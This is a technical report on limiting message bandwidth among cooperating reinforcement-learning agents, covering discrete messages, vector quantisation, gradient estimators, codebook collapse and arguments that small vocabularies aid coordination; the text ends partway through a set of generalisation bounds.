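# Limiting message bandwidth in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: why discrete messages can help coordination and scalability

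## How cooperating agents learn to send messages, and what limiting them means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and share one reward, as a group of search robots might share a point for each person they find. Each agent usually has only a partial observation of the environment, so researchers let the agents send each other messages and learn through training what to put in them.

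The obvious reason to limit messages is that real radio links have little bandwidth, the number of bits that agents may send per step or per episode. Some researchers also expect a tight limit to improve the team's performance, because an agent that can send only one symbol from a small set cannot pass on everything it sees and must select what matters.

In a simple example, a building has four rooms, and the exit is equally likely to be in any of them. One agent sees the exit, its teammate does not, and the team earns its reward only when the teammate gets there. Two bits are enough to identify the room, since 00, 01, 10 and 11 can each stand for one of the four. A typical system would instead send a vector of real numbers, and *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) gives 32 bits per number as the usual precision. A vector of 64 such numbers takes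 2,048 bits, 1,024 times what the task requires.

### The formal problem

The standard model of the cooperative problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, it has nine parts:

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states that the environment can be in, together with the probability of starting in each. In the example, a state records the exit's room and where both agents stand.
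- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes a joint action, a.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward that the whole team receives for taking a in s.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o, a, s′) is the probability that the agents receive the observations o, one each, when a has led to s′.
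- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. It shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ, a rule that sets the probability of each action based on the agent's own history hᵢ of observations and actions. The team's goal is to find the policies with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t.

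Communication adds a set M of possible messages. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every agent chooses an action and a message at each step. The message has no direct effect on the state of the world and changes only what the teammates know. M may contain every vector of 64 real numbers, or just four symbols.

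Finding the best policies is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case effort grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that direct communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they analysed.

Amato credits Pynadath and Tambe with showing that if messages are instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents can do no better than to share all their observations at every step. Limiting messages therefore cannot raise the best return a team could reach in principle, since a team with more symbols than it needs can ignore the extra ones. If a limit helps, it is because training then finds a better policy, or because the policy it finds works better in situations that were absent from training.

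The result changes when sending messages is penalized. Goldman and Zilberstein allow for such a penalty, which may represent bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to competitors, or the computation needed to produce the message. If the reward includes the penalty, a team that sends fewer messages can score higher without coordinating any better, so comparing returns means little without knowing whether they include it.

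### From observation to message to action

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, split each step into two stages:

mᵢ = μᵢ(hᵢ), then aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | hᵢ, {mⱼ})

A neural network μᵢ turns agent i's history into a message mᵢ, and the policy, also a neural network, draws an action aᵢ based on that history and the messages mⱼ from the other agents. In the four-rooms example, the first agent's network encodes what the agent sees as a vector and turns that vector into a message. The teammate's network combines the message with the teammate's history and picks a move. Training repeats this over many episodes and adjusts all the networks' weights to increase the return.

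Systems differ in when messages arrive. Canesse and colleagues let messages arrive within the same step, and agents can exchange several rounds before they act. In Vindbjerg and colleagues' system, a message arrives one step late, so the teammate would make its first move without knowing where the exit is.

Most of this work relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the observations and actions of all agents, and sometimes the true state. Many methods use this access to train a critic, a network that estimates the team's return. After training, the designer discards the critic and each agent runs on its own information. In the basic form of this scheme, agents exchange nothing during execution. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, point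 out that messages let agents share information during execution as well, without a central unit that sees everything. They also warn that badly learned messages can overload the receiving networks and make the team perform worse.

Under this scheme, a designer can limit messages from the first training episode, or let agents exchange rich messages while they learn and limit them only at execution.

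### Ways to limit messages

The number of bits an agent sends depends on how often it sends, to how many teammates, how many numbers each message holds, and how many bits each number takes. A designer can reduce any of these, or replace the numbers with a symbol from a finite set called the vocabulary. The table applies each limit to the agent that sees the exit.

| What the designer limits | What the agent sends | Bits |
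|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 numbers at 32 bits, every step | 2,048 per step |
| Numbers per message | 8 numbers at 32 bits | 256 per step |
| Bits per number | 64 numbers at 4 bits | 256 per step |
| Vocabulary | One of 4 symbols | 2 per step |
| Number of messages | The full vector, one step in ten | About 205 per step on average |
| Recipients | The full vector, to one of four teammates | 2,048 per step, against 8,192 for a copy to each |

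The simplest way to limit messages is to put fewer numbers in each one, but doing this crudely hurts performance. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026) shrank messages from 30% to 5% of the length of an observation in two existing systems, and both won fewer battles in a benchmark built on the game StarCraft. Such losses may overstate the harm from short messages, though. Canesse and colleagues note that in many designs the same vector is both the message and the agent's internal basis for its own decisions, so shrinking it weakens the agent's decisions as well as its messages.

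Using fewer bits for each number in a message vector leaves the vector the same length but makes its values less precise. Kapoor and colleagues go further and set the precision during training. Larger values take more bits, and a penalty on the number of bits pushes the agents to use fewer.

Sending one symbol from a vocabulary of K takes log₂ K bits, and a string of b bits can represent 2ᵇ symbols. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses both single symbols and bit strings as messages. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent sends one of K symbols to the neighbours within its communication range. The agent chooses the symbol by vector quantisation, which replaces its vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, and sends only that entry's index.

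Every digital message comes from a finite set, even one called "continuous". *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) describes how such a message is sent. A converter rounds each number to one of finitely many values, a code turns those values into bits, and the receiver reverses both steps. A vector of 64 numbers at 32 bits each is therefore one choice out of 2²⁰⁴⁸. A small vocabulary differs in that many different observations have to share a symbol.

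The average message for the four rooms can also be shorter than two bits if some rooms are more likely than others. Suppose the exit is in the first room half the time, in the second a quarter of the time, and in each of the others an eighth of the time. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 then use 1.75 bits on average. This is the entropy of the exit's position, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each room, and no code that always identifies the room can have a lower average.

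Kapoor and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. One agent saw a goal on an 8-by-8 grid and another had to walk to it. There were six possible goals of very unequal frequency, and the entropy of their distribution was 1.81 bits. The pair reached the goal every time and learned to use an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal (sending nothing counted as zero bits) and 15.98 for the rarest. The learned code followed the goal frequencies, but it averaged 4.75 bits, when a fixed 3-bit label for each goal would have been enough.

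The remaining limits mostly concern how many messages agents send and to whom, rather than what the messages contain. An agent can learn a gate that opens only when it has something worth sending. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists many such designs. In one that Amato describes, an agent asks for information only when its two best actions look almost equally good. But an agent needs an incentive to close its gate. When Canesse and colleagues tested a well-known gated system on fully cooperative tasks, the gate stayed open practically all the time. Agents can also send messages only to near neighbours, or learn which teammates a message concerns.

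Canesse and colleagues combine several of these limits into one budget, σ × k × d ≤ β, where σ is the share of the team that an agent sends to, k is the number of rounds per step and d is the number of values per message. The budget lets us compare different systems, but it counts values rather than bits, so it does not reflect the savings from a small vocabulary. Even the tightest setting in their tests, β = 1, lets an agent broadcast one 32-bit number per step, sixteen times the two bits needed in the four-room example.

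Many recent systems combine several limits, which makes it hard to attribute their results to any one of them. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine compression, a finite vocabulary and a gate. They report 71.4% less bandwidth and a 181.8% improvement in performance, but the improvement is over a team that does not communicate, so it shows that messages help without testing whether limiting them does. From here on, this report focuses on the finite vocabulary and uses the other limits as comparisons.

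### Learned messages since 2016

Before 2016, engineers mostly wrote the messages by hand. For example, a soccer robot would broadcast its position and its distance to the ball. In 2016, two groups showed that deep neural networks could learn messages. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) proposed two methods, RIAL and DIAL, in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

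RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning) treats a message as one more action. Each agent uses the shared reward to learn the value of sending each symbol, just as it learns the value of a move. This makes it hard for agents to develop a useful code. In the four-room example, only 24 of the 256 ways to assign one of four symbols to each room give each room a different symbol. A bigger problem is that every symbol earns the sender the same average reward as long as the teammate's moves don't depend on the symbol, so the sender has nothing to learn from.

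DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) gets round this by replacing the symbol with a real number during training. The listener's error can then flow back through the message into the sender's network as a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. The sender learns in which direction its message should have differed, whereas in RIAL it learns only how well the team did. At execution, a threshold turns each number into a single bit. DIAL adds noise to the numbers during training to drive them towards two well-separated values, so that the threshold doesn't garble the message.

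Foerster and colleagues tested both methods, RIAL and DIAL, on the same one-bit channel. Both methods found the best policy within 5,000 episodes for a riddle in which three prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. In a harder game, each of two agents had to guess the digit that the other saw, using four one-bit messages. DIAL reached optimal performance, but RIAL failed to learn the game. Both methods had the same bandwidth at execution, so the difference came from training.

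*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, which keeps its messages continuous throughout. Each agent receives the average of its teammates' internal vectors, and gradients pass between agents as in DIAL. On a simulated traffic junction, where a single collision counts as failure, the simplest version of CommNet failed in 2.2% of runs, compared with 15.8% for cars that sent discrete symbols and 20.6% for cars that did not communicate. On an easier junction, discrete symbols did nearly as well as CommNet, with 1.1% failures against 0.3%.

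This looks like early evidence against discrete messages, but the symbol-sending cars differed from CommNet both in having a narrower channel and in learning from reward alone, as in RIAL. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain why discrete messages and reward-only learning tend to go together. A continuous channel in effect joins the agents into one large network, while discrete symbols block the gradient, so each agent has to treat the others as part of its environment. Later methods carry gradients past discrete symbols, but Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had tested these methods on different tasks and with different learning schemes, making them hard to compare fairly.

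A team with a small vocabulary may do better or worse than a team that sends long vectors for several reasons. The limit may help by removing detail that would distract the receiver. Or a limit might only ever remove information, in which case a good system is one that loses little by it. Message size may also matter less than whether the sender ever learns how its message was understood.

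## How an observation becomes one of a few symbols

Vector quantisation lets an agent compute with vectors of real numbers but send symbols from a small vocabulary. The sender finds the entry nearest to its vector in a learned list, called the codebook, and transmits only that entry's position. The receiver looks the entry up in its own copy. Engineers had long used the method in signal processing before van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, found a simple way to train it inside a neural network and used it to compress images and speech. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, adapted it to messages between the parts of a single network, and the steps are the same for messages between separate agents.

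### From a vector to two symbols

Suppose an agent has encoded its observation as the vector h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8). The sender cuts h into G segments of equal length. With G = 2, these are s₁ = (0.9, −0.2) and s₂ = (0.1, 0.8). It then compares each segment with all L entries of the codebook and picks the nearest:

oᵢ = argminⱼ ‖sᵢ − eⱼ‖

Here eⱼ is the codebook entry for symbol j, and oᵢ is the symbol that the sender picks for segment i. The table shows the comparison for a codebook with four entries.

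| Symbol | Codebook entry | Squared distance from s₁ | Squared distance from s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 3.65 | 1.85 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 1.45 | 3.25 |

The message is "1, 2". It takes G log₂ L = 2 × 2 = 4 bits, compared with 128 bits for four numbers at 32 bits each. The receiver looks up both symbols, joins the entries into z = (1, 0, 0, 1), and feeds z and its own history to its policy network.

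If another agent sees nearly the same thing and encodes it as (0.8, −0.1, 0.2, 0.9), its segments are also nearest to entries 1 and 2. It sends "1, 2" as well, so the receiver can't tell the two situations apart. That is useful if the difference was noise and harmful if it mattered. A small difference can also change the symbol. A segment of (0.6, −0.5) becomes symbol 1, but (0.5, −0.6) is slightly closer to entry 4, so the receiver gets (1, 0) in one case and (0, −1) in the other.

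The agents must share a codebook, because a receiver with a different list can't interpret "1, 2" correctly. Liu and colleagues use one codebook for every sender and every segment. Cutting the vector into segments also keeps the codebook short. With two segments, a codebook of four entries allows 4² = 16 different messages, while a single symbol for the whole vector would need 16 entries. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30 entries and 15 segments allow 30¹⁵ messages of about 74 bits each. Most designers fix G and L before training, though in some systems the vocabulary size varies.

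### Training past the missing gradient

In DIAL, the receiver's error flows back through the message as a gradient. Choosing the nearest entry blocks that gradient. If the first number in h rises from 0.9 to 0.91, the sender still picks symbol 1 and the receiver still gets (1, 0), so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. A tiny change in h alters the message only at the border between two symbols, where the output jumps and the gradient doesn't exist.

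Van den Oord and colleagues get round this by copying the gradient from z to h, a method called the straight-through estimator. The training algorithm computes how z should have differed to reduce the error, then applies the same correction to h, as if there had been no quantisation step. Suppose the error would fall if the fourth number in z were higher than 1. The algorithm then adjusts the encoder's weights to raise the fourth number in h, which is 0.8. One such adjustment may not change the message, but many can move a segment across a border, so that the agent sends a different symbol the next time it sees the same thing.

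Programmers write this with a stop-gradient operator, sg. When the network computes its output, sg[x] is simply x. When the training algorithm computes gradients, it treats sg[x] as a constant. The receiver's input is then

z = h + sg[e − h]

where e stands for the joined codebook entries. In the forward direction the two h's cancel and the receiver gets e. In the backward direction the bracket is a constant, so the gradient with respect to h is exactly 1.

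The copied gradient skips the codebook, which therefore needs its own training signal. Liu and colleagues add two terms to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

Loss = Loss_task + (1/G) Σᵢ ‖sg[sᵢ] − e_oᵢ‖² + (β/G) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − sg[e_oᵢ]‖²

- Loss_task measures how badly the system does its job. In reinforcement learning it would be whatever loss the algorithm uses to raise the return.
- The middle term is the codebook loss. It treats the segment as fixed and moves the chosen entry towards it.
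- The last term is the commitment loss. It treats the entry as fixed and moves the segment towards it.

In the example, both squared errors are 0.05, so the codebook loss is 0.05 and, with the usual β of 0.25, the commitment loss is 0.0125. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 would move entry 1 from (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.02), a tenth of the way to the segment assigned to it. Entries 3 and 4 do not move, because no segment is assigned to them.

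The commitment loss pulls together the same pair as the codebook loss, but it moves the encoder's output rather than the codebook vector. Van den Oord and colleagues added it because the encoder's outputs could otherwise grow without limit if the codebook didn't keep up with them. Their results were similar for every weight β from 0.1 to 2.0.

The copied gradient is only an approximation, because it is computed at z = (1, 0, 0, 1) but applied to h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), where the correct gradient may differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measure this error in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* as the gap between the gradients with and without quantisation. If the receiving network is smooth, the gap is at most proportional to the quantisation error, so a codebook that fits the encoder's outputs well also gives the encoder better gradients. But they warn against using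 the gap to compare models, because it also shrinks to zero when a network uses only a few symbols that are easy to match.

Van den Oord and colleagues found that the approximation made image modelling only slightly worse. Their discrete model needed 4.67 bits per dimension to describe small photographs, compared with 4.51 for a similar continuous model (lower is better) and 5.14 for an earlier method that could use discrete variables. In speech, the compressed version kept the words but changed the intonation. They trained that model to reproduce its input, whereas agents train their messages for reward, so the information a message keeps should depend on what helps the receiver act.

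### Other ways to train discrete messages

The oldest alternative does not pass a gradient through the channel. The sender samples a symbol from its current probabilities and, as in RIAL, learns from the reward alone. Under the REINFORCE rule, which Lazaridou and Baroni describe, training raises the probability of symbols that preceded a positive reward and lowers the probability of the others. This approach is slow, but it works on any channel, even one that corrupts messages in unknown ways, because it does not require a model of the channel.

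Gumbel-softmax keeps the random choice of symbol but makes it smooth. The sender gives each symbol i a probability πᵢ, and the algorithm adds random noise gᵢ, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to log πᵢ. Picking the symbol with the highest noisy score gives exactly the same odds as drawing from the original probabilities. Picking the highest is still a jump, so during training the algorithm replaces it with a weighted mixture:

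yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how close the mixture comes to a single symbol. If two symbols have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 10, and 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the higher-scoring symbol gets nearly all the weight. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) recommends starting with a high τ and lowering it during training, but never to zero. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that, in the version that sends a true symbol and uses the mixture only for the gradient, a low temperature makes the gradient more accurate on average but much noisier from one sample to the next.

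A designer can also keep the vector and round each of its numbers separately. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, rescale the message so that every number lies between 0 and 1, divide by a step size, and round to a whole number. With an alphabet of 10 the step is 0.1, so 0.37 goes out as 4 and comes back as 0.4. This is scalar quantisation, and it needs no codebook, because the levels are evenly spaced from the start. The designer controls the number of possible messages through the alphabet size and the number of values in the message. (Kapoor and colleagues leave the precision to training.)

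Carmeli and colleagues tested rounded messages in four games. In three of them, a sender saw a target (an abstract object, a photograph or a sentence) and a receiver had to pick it out from a set of candidates. In the fourth, the receiver had to name the category of a sentence. Rounded messages did as well as continuous ones in all four. The receiver was always right with 10,000 candidate objects, and it was right at least 92% of the time in every other setting except the photograph game with multi-word messages, where accuracy fell to 68%. Results were almost the same whether the agents trained with rounded messages or switched to them only after training.

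Gumbel-softmax did far worse, but the comparison was unequal. In the single-word setting, its sender had at most 100 symbols to identify 1,000 test objects, and it used only 58 different messages. The rounded messages had 100 positions with ten levels each, or about 332 bits. Message capacity can't be the whole explanation, though. With several words, Gumbel-softmax had a million possible messages for the object game, and it still fell behind as the number of candidates grew. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a recurrent network, which produces one word after another, through discrete choices.

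They also varied the length and alphabet size of the rounded messages separately. Increasing the length helped much more. With 50 positions, agents reached their best accuracy in the object game even when each position held a single bit, provided that they had trained with rounded messages. Telling 10,000 objects apart takes only about 13 bits, so a 50-bit message had far more capacity than the game required. These games also trained both networks on the correct answer, which is a much clearer signal than a reward shared by a team at the end of an episode.

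Freed, Sartoretti and Choset (2020), in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise*, tested a different form of rounding on reinforcement learning tasks. The sender adds a small random amount to a number before rounding it, and the receiver subtracts the same amount afterwards. The sender doesn't have to transmit the random amount, because both run the same random number generator from the same seed.

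Suppose the levels are 0.25 apart and the sender wants to convey 0.40. If the random amount is 0.05, the sender rounds 0.45 to 0.50 and the receiver recovers 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the amount is −0.10, the sender rounds 0.30 to 0.25 and the receiver recovers 0.35. The error varies from step to step between −0.125 and 0.125, and every value in that range is equally likely whatever number the sender started with. The recovered number is therefore the original plus independent noise, as in a noisy continuous channel, so its gradient with respect to the original is exactly 1, without the approximation in the straight-through estimator.

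In Freed and colleagues' first task, two agents walked to goals on a 10-by-10 grid, but each could see only the other's goal. Agents that exchanged 40 bits per step learned nearly as fast as agents that sent ten real numbers, while agents that learned their messages from reward alone were far slower. Messages of 20 bits or more performed about as well as real numbers. Performance was slightly worse at 10 bits and even at 5, although naming one of 100 cells takes 6.64 bits. It collapsed at 2 bits.

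In the second task, the agents had to search for their goals, which they could see only from an adjacent cell. Real-valued messages did better in this task because the agents using discrete messages got stuck on a mediocre policy. Freed and colleagues suspect that sixteen levels per number were too coarse.

The method can also handle channels that corrupt messages. The sender scrambles the list of possible messages at random and the receiver unscrambles it, which makes any error independent of the message. With 5% to 10% of bits flipped in the first task, the agents learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, while reward-only learning failed completely. In the search task, flipping even 1% to 2% of bits made training unstable for both methods. Freed's *Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth-Limited Communication Networks* later combined the encoding with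 variable-length messages and a penalty on long ones. In a document classification task without reinforcement learning, this used up to 34 times fewer bits than 32-bit numbers, with no substantial loss of accuracy.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) compares five methods in the same system. All five turn each output of the sender into a single bit, and gradients flow from the receiver back to the sender as in DIAL.

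DIAL's unit sends noisy real numbers during training and a thresholded bit at execution. The plain straight-through method sends a bit in both phases and copies the gradient past the discretization step. Gumbel-softmax sends a weighted mixture of the symbols during training and a sampled bit at execution. The other two methods are hybrids that send bits during training. One, the new proposal, uses the gradient of DIAL's unit, and the other uses the gradient of Gumbel-softmax.

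In the matrix tasks, every agent receives a number, broadcasts one message, and then says whether all the agents got the same number. The team's return is the number of agents that answer correctly. In the speaker–listener task, one agent knows which of three landmarks is the target and the other has to go there, and a return closer to zero is better. The table gives the average return during the last tenth of training, across five runs.

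| Task | DIAL unit | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | DIAL hybrid | Gumbel hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, 3 agents, 4 numbers (maximum 3) | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Matrix, 5 agents, 256 numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matrix, 10 agents, 2 numbers, half of messages corrupted (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker–listener, original learning method | −22.3 | −32.2 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
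| Speaker–listener, with a centralised critic | −13.1 | −23.5 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |

The straight-through method performed best on the clean matrix tasks and worst everywhere else in the table. Noise seems to explain both results. In the 256-number task, straight-through agents came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the others only began to improve after 15,000. The other four methods add noise to the sender's output, so the sender must learn to produce large values before its messages stand out from the noise.

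Methods that add noise did better when messages were corrupted. The channel flipped one random bit in half of the messages, so the agents needed a code with some redundancy, such as 000 for one number and 111 for the other. The methods with noise found such codes. Straight-through agents sent the same message for both numbers and had to guess, which scores about 5 out of 10. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise makes the sender try different messages, which the straight-through method never does.

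The two Gumbel-softmax methods keep adding noise at execution, so they sometimes send the wrong bit.

Vanneste and colleagues tested the methods on two further tasks. When both agents spoke and listened, every method learned to communicate. When one speaker had several listeners, only plain Gumbel-softmax and the DIAL hybrid clearly beat the return that a team can reach without messages. They recommend the hybrid as the only method that never failed. However, in the speaker–listener task with the original learning method, the hybrid scored −30.0, far behind Gumbel-softmax at −21.5, and its results varied widely between runs. The recommendation is therefore better supported for the version with a centralised critic. In their smaller 2022 comparison, they found no single best method and advised against the plain straight-through method and plain Gumbel-softmax because each sometimes failed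 badly.

Neither comparison included vector quantisation, which usually relies on the straight-through gradient and adds no noise of its own. The poor results with corrupted messages are a reason for concern, but they don't show that vector quantisation would also do poorly, because its codebook, unlike a fixed threshold, adapts to the sender's outputs during training.

### Symbols that fall out of use

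In vector quantisation, codebook entries can fall out of use, a problem that fixed levels avoid. Entries 3 and 4 in the worked example received no update because no segment chose them. But every training step changes the encoder, and with it the vectors for all other observations. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explains how this strands an entry. A vector that used to be nearest to entry 3 drifts until it is nearer to entry 1. Once no vector is nearest to entry 3, that entry stops receiving updates and stays where it is while the encoder's vectors move further away. When this happens to many entries, researchers call it codebook collapse.

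The loss of entries can reinforce itself. With fewer entries in use, each vector is further from its replacement, which makes the copied gradient less accurate. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *NSVQ* that this greater distance also makes the encoder drift more.

Collapse wastes the agents' bandwidth. A message drawn from 64 symbols takes 6 bits to send, but if the agents only ever use four of those symbols, it carries at most 2 bits of information.

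The measurements below come from image models, and they suggest that a small vocabulary is much more likely to stay in use than a large one. In *Beyond Stationarity*, one common design with entries of 64 numbers used 66% of a codebook of 64 entries, 3% of a codebook of 1,024, and almost none of a codebook of 8,912. With entries of three numbers, the same design used every entry at the two smaller sizes and 34% at the largest. Cutting a message into segments shortens the entries, so it should also help keep the vocabulary in use.

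The simplest way to keep codebook entries in use is to give them good starting values. Huh and colleagues trained an image classifier with a codebook of 1,024 entries. When the entries started at random values, only 6.8% stayed in use and accuracy was 59.3%. When they started at the centres of clusters that the k-means algorithm found in the encoder's outputs, 81.4% stayed in use and accuracy rose to 67.0%. Liu and colleagues also use k-means to set the starting values of their message codebook.

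Drift can still leave entries unused later, so many systems also replace idle ones. Huh and colleagues moved any entry unused for 20 training steps to a randomly chosen encoder output, which kept 99.8% of the entries active and raised accuracy to 69.3%. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports better image reconstruction from a similar rule, which resets idle entries to an average of recent encoder outputs. Too much replacement can hurt accuracy. Rerunning k-means at every pass through the data kept 99.2% of the entries active, but accuracy ended at 63.7% because the rest of the network had to keep adjusting to new entries.

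Newer methods try to stop entries from falling behind. Some also move the entries near the chosen one, and some pass the whole codebook through a small network so that one update shifts every entry. Larger training batches help too, since more entries get chosen at each step. At 65,536 entries, Lu, Guo and colleagues report that a model without such protection used 1.4% of its codebook, while several models with it used all of theirs. Full use doesn't guarantee good symbols, since the fully used codebooks still gave image errors from 2.10 to 2.88 on the same scale.

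Counting the symbols in use can also miss a collapse. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) describes a codebook in which every entry is used, but one accounts for nearly all the use. If one of four symbols makes up 97% of messages and the other three 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits per message, out of a possible 2 bits. The paper therefore also measures how evenly the entries are used, and considers a collapse fixed only when both the number of entries in use and the evenness are high.

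Using every symbol equally often is a reasonable goal for compressing images, but it can be the wrong one for agents. If the exit in the four-room building is in one room half the time, a sensible code still gives each room its own symbol, so the agents use the symbols unevenly. To use all four equally often, they would have to assign two symbols to the most common room and a single shared symbol to the two rarest, and the teammate could no longer tell those two rooms apart.

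## The case that a small vocabulary helps agents coordinate

The team loses nothing when observations that share a symbol differ only in ways that don't matter to the receiver. Liu and colleagues (2021) argued for the stronger claim that sharing symbols makes the team better at its task, even when there is no penalty for using bandwidth. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to messages whose size depends on the input.

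Limiting message bandwidth can't raise the best possible return, so any benefit must come from its effect on learning. The two papers give four reasons to expect such a benefit, each with its own testable consequences.

### Why fewer symbols might help

Agents with few symbols have fewer meanings to agree on. A receiver has to learn how to respond to each message, and relearn when training changes how the sender encodes what it sees. With four symbols it has four responses to learn, but with 64 real numbers it has to respond sensibly across a 64-dimensional space whose regions keep changing meaning as the sender learns. Liu and colleagues compare the agents to people. If everyone spoke a different language, learning to communicate would be slow, and experience with one partner would be little use with the next. All senders in their system therefore share one codebook.

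If a small shared vocabulary helps by making different agents encode things the same way, a team that uses one should need fewer training episodes, and the reduction should grow with the number of different senders. Giving each agent its own codebook should remove much of the benefit. Agents that all run copies of the same network should gain little, because they already encode things the same way. Even with a short list of meanings, agents still have to work out which symbol gets which meaning, which is the problem that made RIAL so slow.

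Symbols can also hide differences that don't matter. Two people may have different ideas of what a cat is, but both can use the word "cat". In the earlier worked example, two slightly different vectors both became the message "1, 2", so the receiver never had to learn that they meant the same thing. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with random vectors, training an attention layer, which weighs several inputs by their relevance, to pick out one particular vector from among distractors. Quantising the layer's output made it less sensitive to distractors that were not used in training.

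This benefit should be largest when observations are noisy or full of irrelevant detail, and close to zero in a clean grid world. Near the border between two symbols, quantisation enlarges small differences instead. In the earlier example, it replaces two border segments that are 0.14 apart with entries that are 1.41 apart.

A third benefit would come when the team meets something new. If the exit is in a room with unfamiliar wallpaper, a continuous encoder may produce a vector unlike any the teammate has seen, and the teammate could respond unpredictably. A quantiser replaces that vector with a familiar entry. If messages are divided into segments, agents can also combine familiar parts into new messages, such as "1, 4" after using "1, 2" and "3, 4" in training. Liu and colleagues expect this to make it easier to swap one component for another.

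The advantage should therefore grow as the test situations move further from the training situations. But a familiar symbol may be the wrong one, and the teammate then confidently walks to the wrong room. The training loss also doesn't make each segment carry a separate meaning, so "1, 4" may not mean what its parts suggest. Liu and colleagues found better performance in changed conditions, but they tested single networks rather than teams of separate agents, and they chose tasks in which discrete terms could describe what the parts of the network had to communicate.

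Finally, the 2022 paper argues that limiting communication pushes agents to specialise. The idea comes from networks made of many modules, only a few of which can communicate at each step. Since the network can't apply all its skills at once, each module learns a narrower skill, and narrow skills are easier to learn separately than in one tangled combination. Agents with small vocabularies should then take on more distinct roles, learn from fewer samples, and keep working when regrouped into new teams.

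This argument has the least support of the four. It takes a limit on how many modules communicate and applies it to how much each message can hold. Agents may also need messages in order to specialise, since two search robots that can't tell each other where they have been may search the same rooms. Liu and colleagues' experiments with agents measured team performance, but not whether team members took on different roles.

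### The generalisation bounds

The 2021 paper supports its case with two theorems about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average error on its training samples and its average error on new ones. With quantised messages, the following holds for every message k at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|E[φₖ(q(h))] − (1/n) Σᵢ φₖ(q(hᵢ))| ≤ α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Without quantisation, the corresponding result is

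|E[φₖ(h)] − (1/n) Σᵢ φₖ(hᵢ)| ≤ α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ς̄ₖR/√n

- h is the sender's vector, m is how many numbers it contains, and R is the greatest length it can have.
- q(h) is the vector after quantisation with G segments and L codebook entries.
- n is the number of training samples, and hᵢ is the vector from sample i.
- E is the average over all the vectors that the sender might produce.
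- φ is any function that turns the receiver's input into a score, such as the receiver's network followed by a measure of its error.
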